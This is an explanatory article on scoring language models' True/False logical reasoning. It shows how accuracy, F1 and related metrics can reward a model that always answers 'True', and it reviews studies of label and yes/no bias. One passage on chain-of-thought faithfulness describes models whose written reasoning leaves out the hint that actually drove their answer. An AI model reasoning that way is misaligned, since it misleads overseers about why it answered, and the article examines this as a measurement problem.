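# Faithfulness versus accuracy in language-model reasoning: how a constant "True" answer can look like logical competence

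## True/False reasoning tests and the four meanings of faithfulness

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers often measure how well these models reason with True/False tests, which give a model a few premises and ask whether a statement follows from them. The usual score is accuracy, the share of answers that match the answer key. Many papers also report "faithfulness", a word with several unrelated meanings in this research. Accuracy and faithfulness can differ widely, for example when a model gives the same answer to every question.

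Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a test called ProntoQA out of problems much like this one:

> Every cat is a carnivore. No carnivore is herbivorous. Fae is a cat. True or false: Fae is not herbivorous.

The answer is True, and the proof takes two steps. Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore; Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is not herbivorous. A model that answers "True" to every problem gets this one right, but it would have given the same answer if the last line had read "Fae is herbivorous" or if the premises had been about the weather. A correct answer to this problem alone is therefore no evidence that the model carried out either step, or even that its output depends on the premises.

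### How a test item is built

Each item has premises that the model must take as given, a conclusion it has to judge, and a gold label, which is the answer the test counts as correct. Papers also call the conclusion the query, the statement or the hypothesis.

In these tests, "True" means that a conclusion follows from the premises, not that it is true in the world. One item in *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states that either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark, and that in either case fertilizers contain phosphorus. Relics and dogs have no bearing on what fertilizers contain, but the model must accept the premises as given. The conclusion that fertilizers contain phosphorus follows from them, so the gold label is True. Many real fertilizers do contain phosphorus, but the label does not depend on that. Chen and colleagues drew their sentences at random from a large collection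 of general statements so that a model would gain little from what it already knew about relics or dogs.

Most gold labels come from a computer program, or from people whose work a program then checks. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) built the RuleTaker test in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* by generating random facts and rules in formal logic and having a program derive everything that follows from them. They then picked statements from both the derived and underived facts and translated each problem into simple English. For *FOLIO*, Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had students and researchers write the problems by hand. The writers paired each sentence with a formula in first-order logic, a formal language that can express "all" and "some". An inference engine then checked that the formulas gave the intended labels.

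Some labels are still wrong. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) lists six items in ProofWriter, a successor to RuleTaker, that have the gold label Unknown even though the premises prove or refute the statement.

### Why some tests add "Unknown"

Premises often leave a statement undecided. In one RuleTaker problem, Bob is big and round, and anyone who is young and round is kind. The premises don't imply that Bob is young, and no other rule leads to kindness, so we can't prove that he is kind. We can't prove that he is unkind either.

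Clark and colleagues label this item False because they use the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything the premises do not prove counts as false. Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing proof does not make a statement false, so the right answer is Unknown.

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) released the *ProofWriter* test in closed-world and open-world versions. In the closed-world version, the only answers are True and False. If "Bob is kind" cannot be proved, it is False and "Bob is not kind" is True. Negative premises would therefore be redundant, so this version has none. The open-world version allows them because a statement's gold label there is False only if it can be proved not to hold.

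In an open-world test, the premises can entail the conclusion, entail its negation, or do neither. A FOLIO problem about wild turkeys has a conclusion of each kind. The premises list six types of wild turkey, state that Tom is a wild turkey, and rule out five of the types for him. It is True that Tom belongs to the sixth type, the Ocellated, and False that he is an Eastern wild turkey. Whether Joey is a wild turkey is Unknown, since Joey does not appear in the premises.

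Which assumption fits depends on how complete the information is, and neither is more logical than the other. A name missing from an airline's passenger list is good evidence that the person was not on the flight, but a name missing from a traveller's diary is hardly evidence of anything. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) is a test built around this point. In one of its problems, a software service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. Service F has passed its unit tests, but the premises contain nothing about approval. The question is whether Service F may go into production. The gold label is "unknown" if the instruction is to read the record as open and "false" if the instruction is to read it as closed, though the facts and rules are the same. In a "local" version, the closed reading applies only to properties that the prompt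 lists as complete.

ProntoQA has no Unknown label and doesn't need one, because every query can be proved or refuted. Saparov and He generate a proof first, then use a virtual coin toss to choose either its conclusion or the negation of that conclusion as the query. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, class ProntoQA as a closed-world test, but the closed-world assumption never affects the answer to queries built this way. They put the chance of a correct random answer at 50% on ProntoQA, which has two labels, and at about 33% on FOLIO and the open-world ProofWriter, which have three.

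### Gold labels against answers

On a test with two labels, every answer falls into one of four cells.

| | Model answers True | Model answers False |
|---|---|---|
| **Gold label True** | True positive (hit) | False negative (miss) |
| **Gold label False** | False positive (false alarm) | True negative (correct rejection) |

The names in brackets come from signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well an observer tells two kinds of event apart. "Positive" means only that the model answered True. If the test also includes Unknown, the table has three rows and three columns, unless the researcher merges False and Unknown into one "not True" category. In that case, answering True to an Unknown item is also a false positive.

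The *base rate* is the share of test items whose gold label is True. It is a property of the test, and the test's builders often choose it. Clark and colleagues gave RuleTaker equal numbers of True and False items, a base rate of 50%, and ProntoQA's coin toss produces about the same rate. FOLIO's test set has 87 True items, 78 False and 61 Unknown, a base rate of 38.5%.

*Label bias* is a model's tendency to give one answer more often than another whatever the item contains. Counting the model's answers is not enough to establish it, because a model that answers True to 80% of the items may be right every time if True is the correct answer to 80% of them. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) measures label bias on Yes/No questions as accuracy on the items where Yes is correct minus accuracy on the items where No is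 correct. The result is +1 for a model that always answers Yes and −1 for one that always answers No. Because it is 0 both for a perfect model and for one that tosses a coin, a low bias does not show that a model is skilled.

The extreme case is a *constant responder*, a term Hasan and colleagues also use, which gives the same answer to every item. If that answer is True, the right-hand column of the table stays empty. On 100 items with a base rate of 60%, the model has 60 hits and 40 false alarms, with no misses and no correct rejections. It gets all the True items right and all the False items wrong, so the proportion of True items alone determines its accuracy.

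### Four meanings of "faithfulness"

*Written-reasoning faithfulness* is how well a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. Models usually write this reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. The idea goes back to 2020, when Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg defined a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", as quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). A chain of thought can be unfaithful because it includes reasons that played no part in the answer, or because it leaves out something that did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes tests of the second failure, in which the prompt contains a hint at an answer. If a hint led a model to answer True about Fae, and its chain of thought set out the two-step proof without mentioning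 the hint, the written reasoning would be unfaithful even though every line is valid. Researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests. These tests make different assumptions and can give different results, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out.

*Circuit faithfulness* is how closely a selected part of a network, called a circuit, reproduces the whole network's behaviour. Measuring it does not require a chain of thought. On a True/False test, a circuit is faithful if, on its own, it favours "True" over "False" by the same margin as the full network on each item. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), for example, gives faithfulness scores for circuits that keep only 5% of a network's edges, the connections between its components.

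*Translation faithfulness* is whether a formal-logic version of a problem keeps the meaning of the original text. It matters when a language model translates the problem and a separate program, a solver, works out the answer. A formula that means "every carnivore is a cat" is an unfaithful translation of "every cat is a carnivore", even if the solver reasons from it correctly. Schoelkopf and colleagues told FOLIO's annotators to preserve the meaning of each sentence as far as possible, but they scored language models' translations by whether the formulas were grammatical and whether the solver reached the gold label. A wrong formula can pass both checks by luck, and they left a more reliable measure to future work.

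*Source faithfulness* means that a response contains only what the supplied text supports. This is the common meaning of faithfulness in research on summaries and question answering. *GRACE* (2026) gives an example of a failure. The passage states that a group must be united to have political influence, but a model's reasoning step changes this to say that an inability to unite is necessary for influence.

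Faithfulness in any of the four senses is different from correctness. Suppose the constant responder writes "I answer True to every question" before each answer. This is a highly faithful account of where the answer came from. A tiny circuit that only pushed the output towards "True" could also match the whole network closely, and so earn a high circuit score. On a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, half the model's answers would still be wrong.

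The scores can also differ in other ways. A model may reach its answer about Fae by habit and then write out the proof from the premises, so that its reasoning is faithful to the source but doesn't show what caused the answer. If a system faithfully translates one of the six mislabelled ProofWriter items and solves it correctly, the test will mark its answer wrong.

Researchers often use "faithfulness" more loosely than these definitions, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that many researchers confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the model's own decision process. Some also include correctness in their definition. Wang and colleagues describe one group that graded responses by hand and called a response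 faithful only if the answer was correct and the reasoning sound. Another group called a response faithful when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) include both accuracy and agreement with the source in their definition in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*.

### A working test of genuine inference

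One correct answer cannot show whether a model inferred it or gave it out of habit, so the test has to compare answers across related items. Here a model counts as making a genuine inference if its answer changes to the new item's gold label when the logic changes, and stays the same when only the wording changes.

In Fae's case, a model that infers should still answer True if the cat is renamed Max, or if the question becomes "Does it follow that Fae is not herbivorous?" It should switch to False if the query becomes "Fae is herbivorous". In an open-world test, it should switch to Unknown if the premise that Fae is a cat is removed. The Service F problem is a harder case of the same kind, because the facts and the question stay the same and the answer has to change when one instruction does.

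Both halves of the test are necessary. A constant responder always passes the rewording half because its answer never changes, but it fails whenever the logically correct answer is different. A model that reacts to surface details may change its answer often, but at the wrong times. Hasan and colleagues include both halves by asking about the same inference in several phrasings, with different names and activities, and by asking negated versions ("Is it false that...?") for which the correct answer flips.

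Hasan and colleagues note that a question starting "Is it not probable that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, which makes Yes a natural reply whatever the logic requires. An unexpected answer may therefore reflect how the model read the wording rather than how it reasoned, so a careful test also asks the question in a plainer form.

The definition is also purely behavioural. It covers a model's answers but not how the model reaches them, so a model could in principle pass by using a shortcut that happens to work on every variant a researcher tried. Saparov and He add distracting sentences to their problems to remove the shortcuts they could foresee. Clark and colleagues claimed only that their models reproduced the input-output behaviour of a formal reasoner, and left open whether the models were "actually" reasoning.

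## How accuracy and F1 score a model that always answers True

A model that always answers True fails the working test of inference, but most published scores are not based on that test. They combine the four cells of the table into one number that measures how well the model's answers match the gold labels. These scores do not measure faithfulness in any of the four senses, and a model that always gives the same answer can do well on some of them.

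### Scores in terms of the base rate

Let π be the base rate. A model that answers True to all N items has πN hits (TP in the table), (1 − π)N false alarms (FP), no misses (FN) and no correct rejections (TN).

| Score | Formula | Always-True model | π = 0.5 | π = 0.7 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | π | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| Precision for True | TP / (TP + FP) | π | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
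| Recall for True | TP / (TP + FN) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F1 for True | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 2π / (1 + π) | 0.667 | 0.824 | 0.947 |
| F1 for False | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | mean of the two F1 scores | π / (1 + π) | 0.333 | 0.412 | 0.474 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of TP / (TP + FN) and TN / (TN + FP) | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Precision is the share of the model's True answers that are correct, and recall is the share of True items that the model answers True. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A model that always answers True has a precision of π, the share of items that are True, and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π).

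The model never answers False, so its precision for that label is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) note in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that F1 can still be calculated from counts when the harmonic mean of precision and recall is undefined. For this model, that calculation gives an F1 score of 0 for the label False.

When a test set contains both True and False items, the constant responder's F1 for True is higher than its accuracy. The formula for F1 leaves out correct rejections, so having none does not directly lower the model's score. False items lower it only by adding false alarms.

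Accuracy includes correct rejections but weights them by how common False items are. If π is the share of items that are True, accuracy equals π times the accuracy on True items plus (1 − π) times the accuracy on False items. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give an extreme case in which only 1% of items are positive. A rule that always answers "negative" then has an accuracy of 0.990 but a balanced accuracy of 0.500, because balanced accuracy gives both kinds of item the same weight.

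### When the constant responder outscores a reasoner

Suppose a test has 140 True items and 60 False ones, a base rate of 70%. A model that reasons imperfectly gets 75% of each kind right. It has 105 hits, 35 misses, 45 correct rejections and 15 false alarms.

| | Accuracy | F1 for True | F1 for False | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner, 75% right on both kinds | 0.750 | 0.808 | 0.643 | 0.725 | 0.750 |
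| Always True | 0.700 | 0.824 | 0 | 0.412 | 0.500 |

The reasoner scores higher than the constant responder on accuracy but lower on F1 for True. It also scores higher on macro-F1, because that metric includes F1 for False, an answer the constant responder never gives.

Suppose a reasoner is right on a share *a* of both the True and the False items, and π is the share of items that are True. Its correct True answers make up πa of the test and its errors make up 1 − a, so its F1 for True is 2πa/(2πa + 1 − a). This exceeds 2π/(1 + π), the F1 of a model that always answers True, only if *a* is greater than 1/(2 − π). When 70% of the items are True, the threshold is 0.769, so a reasoner that is right 75% of the time scores slightly below the model that always answers True.

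On a balanced test the threshold is 0.667. A reasoner that is right 60% of the time beats the constant responder on accuracy, 0.60 to 0.50, but loses on F1, 0.60 to 0.667. Using equal numbers of True and False items, as in RuleTaker, therefore stops a constant responder from getting a high accuracy but not a high F1.

Lipton and colleagues prove a more general result about models that have no information about which items are True. Suppose such a model answers True to *c* items out of N, chosen arbitrarily. On average πc of those answers are right, so its expected F1 is 2πc/(πN + c). This fraction grows with *c* whatever the base rate π, so always answering True maximizes expected F1. On a balanced test, answering True more often is enough to raise expected F1 from 0.5 for a coin toss to 0.667 for a model that always answers True.

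The effect also applies to models that have information about the answer. Lipton and colleagues show that a model with accurate probabilities gets its highest F1 by answering True whenever the probability of True is at least half of the best F1 it can reach. To maximize F1, a model whose best F1 is 0.8 should answer True whenever that probability is at least 40%, even when False is more likely.

Reversals of this kind occur in published results. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The models had to answer "correct" if the conclusion followed and "incorrect" if it did not. Two of them leaned in opposite directions:

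| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | 99.2% | 42.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 61.0% | 93.1% | 73.7% |

Qwen rejected most of the syllogisms, including more than half of the valid ones. Gemma accepted nearly all the valid ones and more than half of the invalid ones. Qwen's accuracy is about 4 points higher, but Gemma's F1 is about 14 points higher. Macro-F1, calculated from the same figures, is like accuracy in being higher for Qwen, at about 0.70 compared with 0.67 for Gemma.

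A model that answered "correct" to all 160 syllogisms would have had an accuracy of 47.5%, since 76 of them are valid. Its F1 would have been 64.4%, higher than that of five of the 14 models, even though all five were more accurate. Poddar and colleagues used accuracy as their main score because the two labels were almost equally common, and accuracy was the safer choice for this set of problems.

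Accuracy is less reliable when the labels are uneven. In *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) compared 17 models' results on their own test with the models' results on existing tests. The agreement was weaker than usual for the first-order logic part of LogiEval, and they traced this to its labels, 80% of which were positive. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that mostly answered yes, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which tried to reason and sometimes answered no. Always answering yes would have given an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.889.

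### Averages over the labels

Researchers often use macro-F1 when labels are uneven. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found that many papers justify their choice of score with little more than "the labels are imbalanced". He also points out that two scores go by the name macro-F1. One is the mean of the labels' F1 scores, as in the tables above. The other is the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, with both averages taken over the labels. The two can differ by up to 0.5. For the always-True model they are equal, provided that the undefined precision for False counts as 0.

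When most items are labelled True, other ways of averaging F1 give the always-True model a higher score than macro-averaging does. "Micro-F1" pools the counts for all labels and equals accuracy when each item has one label. "Weighted F1" averages the labels' F1 scores in proportion to how common each label is. At a base rate of 90%, the always-True model has an F1 of 0.947 for True, 0.900 with micro-averaging, 0.853 with weighting, 0.474 with macro-averaging and 0 for False. If a paper reports "F1" without naming the label or the average, a reader can't tell which of these scores to compare it with.

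Macro-F1 also depends on more than skill. On a balanced test, a model that answers by coin toss scores 0.5 and one that always gives the same answer scores 0.333, though neither uses the premises. Opitz shows that a guesser gets its highest macro-F1 when it gives each answer as often as that label occurs, so the score partly rewards matching the base rate.

With two labels, balanced accuracy has an expected value of 0.5 for any model that ignores the items, however often the model answers True. Opitz describes it as the accuracy a model would have if all labels were equally common. It depends only on how often the model is right on True items and on False items, so changing the proportion of each does not affect it.

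That also means balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that always gives the same answer from one that answers by coin toss. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false items shows the difference. The always-True model scores 100% on true items and 0% on false ones, so its competence floor is 0, while the coin-tossing model scores about 50% on both.

### Tests with three labels

If True, False and Unknown are equally common, the always-True model has an accuracy of 0.333. Its precision for True is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for True is 0.5. Its F1 scores for False and Unknown are both 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.167. Its balanced accuracy, now the mean of three recalls, is 0.333.

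FOLIO's test set is close to this case. Always answering True to its 226 items, 87 of which are True, gives an accuracy of 0.385, an F1 for True of 0.556 and a macro-F1 of 0.185. If False and Unknown are merged into a single "not True" label, the model's answers, accuracy and F1 for True stay the same. But macro-F1 rises to 0.278, because it now averages two labels instead of three, and balanced accuracy rises from 0.333 to 0.5. Scores from a three-label test and its merged version are therefore not comparable.

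With three labels, the constant answer that scores highest may be Unknown. *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on True/False/Unknown problems, half of which had the gold label Unknown. In one condition, where the prompt suggested an answer, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of exactly 50%. They got 100% of the Unknown items right and 0% of the others, which is what answering Unknown every time would produce.

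Without the suggestion, GPT-3.5-turbo got 76% of the Unknown items and 21% of the True and False items right, for an accuracy of 48.75%. With the suggestion, its accuracy rose slightly even though it no longer got any True or False items right. Ling and colleagues also take the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which reflects this failure because it is 0 if either percentage is 0.

### A solver pipeline that never answered True

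Results on ProntoQA show how much the choice of questions and metrics can matter. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) had five models answer ProntoQA questions in two ways. In the first, the model reasoned and answered in ordinary text. In the second, it translated the problem into code for Z3, a program that solves logic problems, and the solver's result decided the answer. The second method therefore depends on how faithfully the model translates the problem.

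One set of questions, drawn from the training data, contained only true statements, so false positives were impossible and every model had a precision of 1.0 with both methods. That includes DeepSeek V3, whose solver code identified only 221 of 491 true statements as true. Ganguly and colleagues say that the perfect precision follows from the design. But the ProntoQA figures in their main accuracy comparison match the results on this set, where a model that always answered True would have scored 100%.

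Another test set had 258 true and 242 false statements. The solver code written by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, got all the false statements right and none of the true ones, just as a model that always answers False would. The last row of the table shows what a model that always answers True would score on the same 500 statements.

| | Hits | Misses | Correct rejections | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 for True | F1 for False | Balanced accuracy |
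|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, solver code | 0 | 258 | 242 | 0 | 48.4% | 0 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Always True | 258 | 0 | 0 | 242 | 51.6% | 0.68 | 0 | 0.5 |

Neither row's model distinguishes true statements from false ones. Their accuracies differ by 3.2 points, which is just the difference between the percentages of true and false statements. F1 for True makes one look like a complete failure and the other like a passable reasoner, and F1 for False reverses this.

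DeepSeek R1's text answers to the same questions were perfect, with 253 hits and 242 correct rejections, though these counts leave out five of the 500 items. The model could clearly do the logic, so its zero hits through the solver reflect that route, where either the formulas tended to come out as "unsatisfiable" or the proofs failed. On the true-only set, its solver code had found 372 of 500 statements to be true, so those results did not suggest that it would find none in the mixed set.

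Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite, a small model from Google, had similarly surprising results in its text answers. It got 499 of 500 right on the true-only set but 56% right on the mixed one. A tendency to answer True cannot explain this drop, because the model got only 53% of the *true* statements in the mixed set right. Something besides the mix of labels must have changed between the two runs.

The solver code of the larger Gemini Flash 2.0 came close to the always-True pattern on FOLIO, with 63 hits, 7 misses, 42 false alarms and no correct rejections. Its F1 was 0.72, below the 0.77 that answering True to all 112 items would have given. Without that comparison, 0.72 would look like a decent result.

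### Matthews correlation and Cohen's kappa

Two other common scores use all four cells and put guessing at 0. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between the gold labels and the answers, with True as 1 and False as 0:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, to 1, when every answer is right. Gemini Flash 2.0's solver code scores −0.20 on FOLIO, slightly worse than guessing.

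*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends the MCC with a medical example. A program examines 91 sick and 9 healthy people, and labels 90 of the sick people and all 9 healthy people as sick. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 score is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03.

*Cohen's kappa* compares the accuracy with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

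κ = (accuracy − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If the model answers True to a share *q* of the items, the chance agreement pₑ is πq + (1 − π)(1 − q). For the always-True model, *q* is 1, so pₑ is π. The model's accuracy is also π, so kappa is 0.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is undefined for a model that always answers True, because answers that never vary make both the numerator and denominator of the formula 0. Chicco and Jurman replace the empty cells of the confusion matrix with a tiny number and let it shrink towards 0. The coefficient then also approaches 0, so they propose 0 as the score.

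Kappa is undefined only if pₑ is 1, which happens when every gold label is True and the model always answers True. On the true-only ProntoQA set, the Matthews correlation and balanced accuracy are undefined for every model because there are no False items.

The Matthews correlation is unstable near the undefined case. Suppose 90 of 100 items are True and a model answers True to all but one. If that one item is False, the score is 0.30, a weak positive correlation. If it is True, the score is −0.03, which is almost no correlation. Chicco and Jurman acknowledge that very uneven results can make the score fluctuate widely.

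The Matthews correlation and kappa also depend on the base rate, as Baygin and colleagues show. The reasoner that gets 75% of each kind of item right scores 0.50 on both measures when the test is balanced. At a base rate of 90%, its Matthews correlation falls to 0.33 and its kappa to 0.26, while its balanced accuracy stays at 0.75. Both scores are useful for comparing models on one test, but a difference between tests may come only from their different base rates.

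Signal detection theory measures separately how far a model leans towards True, with the criterion c, and how well it distinguishes True cases from False ones, with the sensitivity d′. None of the summaries above separates the two.

### When one label matters more

A defender of F1 can reply that the score ignores correct rejections by design. It became popular in information retrieval, where a search engine has to find a few relevant documents among millions. Almost every document is a correct rejection, so a score that counted them would make even a poor search engine look nearly perfect.

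In that setting, F1 rightly gives constant responders a low score. If 1% of the documents are relevant, returning all of them gives an F1 of 0.02. The score is low because the positive label is rare. But True is seldom rare in a logic test. Even in FOLIO's test set, which has three labels, True makes up 38.5% of the items.

It is often reasonable to care more about one label. The F-beta score lets a researcher set the balance, with β above 1 favouring recall and β below 1 favouring precision:

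Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

Suppose a model checks whether a safety property follows from a design, and wrongly answering "True" is worse than missing a true case. Precision then matters more than recall, so β = 0.5 is a natural choice. At a base rate of 70%, the reasoner from the earlier example is ahead again, scoring 0.847 to the always-True model's 0.745. With β = 2, the reasoner scores 0.772 and the always-True model 0.921.

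Plain F1 weights precision and recall equally, and a researcher who uses it should be able to say why that suits the task. Lipton and colleagues object to its use for classifying tumours as benign or malignant, where both kinds of error are serious. F1 has a similar problem on a test of logical reasoning. The False items test whether the model can reject a conclusion that does not follow, but F1 for True does not count correct rejections.

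A high score for a model that always answers True is fair for some uses. If a person will check every "True" and the only serious mistake is to overlook a valid conclusion, the model makes no serious mistakes. But it saves no work, because the person still has to check every item.

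## Which answers models favour and where the preference comes from

The always-True model is an extreme case of label bias. Real models usually vary their answers, but many give one answer more often than the items justify, and that answer is often something other than True. The studies of this bias look only at answers, so they do not measure faithfulness in any of its four senses.

### Which way models lean

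Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large, a small language model, on FOLIO problems. In a later revision of their 2022 paper, they also tested GPT-4 with eight worked examples in its prompt. Both models answered True more often than False or Unknown. RoBERTa was correct on 61.9% of the items labelled False or Unknown, and GPT-4 on 54.0%.

GPT-4's accuracy on the whole test was 64.2%, which implies that it got about 80% of the True items right. RoBERTa's was 62.1%, which implies that it got about 62% of the True items right, almost the same as on the others. If these figures describe the same runs, only GPT-4 did clearly better on True items than on the others.

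A model can also answer True too often because of faulty logic, even if it has no general preference for True. In one FOLIO problem, the premises are that butterflies have thin antennae, moths are not butterflies, and *Cerura vinula* is a moth. Both models answered True to the conclusion that *Cerura vinula* does not have thin antennae. The gold label is Unknown, because the premises leave open whether moths have thin antennae too.

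In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, Wang and Shi (2025) controlled for the type of argument. They generated 24,000 questions, half with the gold label Yes, and gave them to ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In a typical question, the model is told that Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book, and that Jane isn't watching a show. It then has to answer whether we can infer that John is reading a book. Other versions put "may" or "must" into the statements. For each question, Wang and Shi measured how the model divided its probability between Yes and No.

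The models favoured Yes in the plain versions, slightly less so with "may", and favoured No with "must". Wang and Shi collected 710 answers from people and found no matching tendency to reject "must" statements. They suggest that the models' architecture or training may be responsible, but they did not test this.

These averages combine models that lean in opposite directions. Across the types of argument in Wang and Shi's results, Phi-2 gave the correct answer an average of 65% of the probability on valid arguments and 41% on invalid ones, while Yi-34B gave it 35% and 69%. A single model's preference also varied with the type of argument. Yes is the correct answer both for "or" arguments like the one about Jane and John and for arguments of the form "if not A, then B; not B; therefore A", but Mixtral 8x7B gave it 96% of the probability on the first type and only 2% on the second.

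Other studies found that models favour No. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 6,600 yes/no questions, with Yes and No correct equally often, and all 12 moderately favoured No. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer 91% of the time and was 59% accurate. The instruction-tuned version gave its favoured answer 63% of the time and was 87% accurate.

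The same 12 models behaved differently on a task with three numbered options, where they strongly favoured "1", the code for "the premise entails the conclusion". Because "1" always stood for entailment, they may have favoured either the answer or the number. Hasan and colleagues also found strong preferences in both directions among their 29 models.

Research on lie detection has found that people who judge whether others are lying tend to believe them, which psychologists call *truth bias*. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites truth-bias rates of 67–99% for early language models and an average of 59.3% for more recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) collected 4,800 judgements from eight models and found that the reasoning models had less truth bias than the other models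 but more than people.

A truth-bias rate is the share of statements a model judges honest, so it shows a bias only if it exceeds the share that were honest. The separate results for honest and deceptive statements are better evidence. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 did well on the honest statements and poorly on the deceptive ones. But judging honesty is a different task from judging whether a conclusion follows from premises, so a model could have opposite biases on the two tasks.

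### A lean towards "No", or towards rejection?

A related problem in surveys is *acquiescence bias*, people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it with 7,595 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, asking each question in five ways. A neutral version offered two descriptions, such as "valid" and "void". Others asked whether the first description was right, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with it.

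In English, the models answered No to the plain yes/no question 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the second description in the neutral version. When the question was "Do you disagree?", No meant accepting the first description, but four of the five models still answered No more often than they had chosen the second description in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

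This conclusion depends on using the neutral version as the baseline, and most of the models chose the first description far too often in that version. The table instead compares their English answers with the gold labels.

| | Chose the first description (neutral) | Said Yes to the plain question | Said Yes to "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number | 1,679 | 1,679 | 1,715 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 2,004 |
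| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 2,660 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 1,789 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 3,125 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,918 |

By this comparison, no model said No too often to both questions. Mistral, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o said Yes too rarely to the plain question and too often to "Do you disagree?". In both cases they rejected the description too often, which suggests a tendency to reject rather than a preference for either word. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma said Yes too often to both questions, which fits a preference for the word "yes". Braun's data show that rewording a question changes the answers, but they do not establish a general preference for "no".

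A model may favour "yes" because of the word itself, because it is often the first option listed, or because it accepts whatever the question proposes. To separate these possibilities, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied all three independently in 1.35 million trials, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, put "yes" or "no" first, and in other versions replaced the two words with neutral labels such as A and B.

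A consistent model that says yes to "Do you approve?" should say no to "Do you oppose?". Huang scored departures from this on a scale from −1, for a model that says no to both, to +1, for one that says yes to both. If *d*₁ is the score with "yes" printed first and *d*₂ the score with "no" printed first, then:

effect of the word = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

effect of position = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest score, −0.91 when "yes" was printed first. Its preference for the word "no" contributed −0.70, and its preference for the option printed last contributed −0.21. Printing "no" first reverses the effect of position and gives a score of −0.49. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for accepting or rejecting what the question proposed.

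GPT-5.6-Luna, also without extended reasoning, had the opposite pattern. Its yes/no score was close to zero (−0.08), so it would have passed an ordinary test with reversed questions. But with neutral labels, it preferred accepting the proposal (+0.42), whether that meant approving or opposing. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had measurable bias, and newer models were not consistently better. Moral dilemmas have no gold labels, so these results cannot show how much such a bias would reduce accuracy on a logic test. They do show that a preference for "True" could come from the word itself, its position in the list of options, or a tendency to accept the conclusion.

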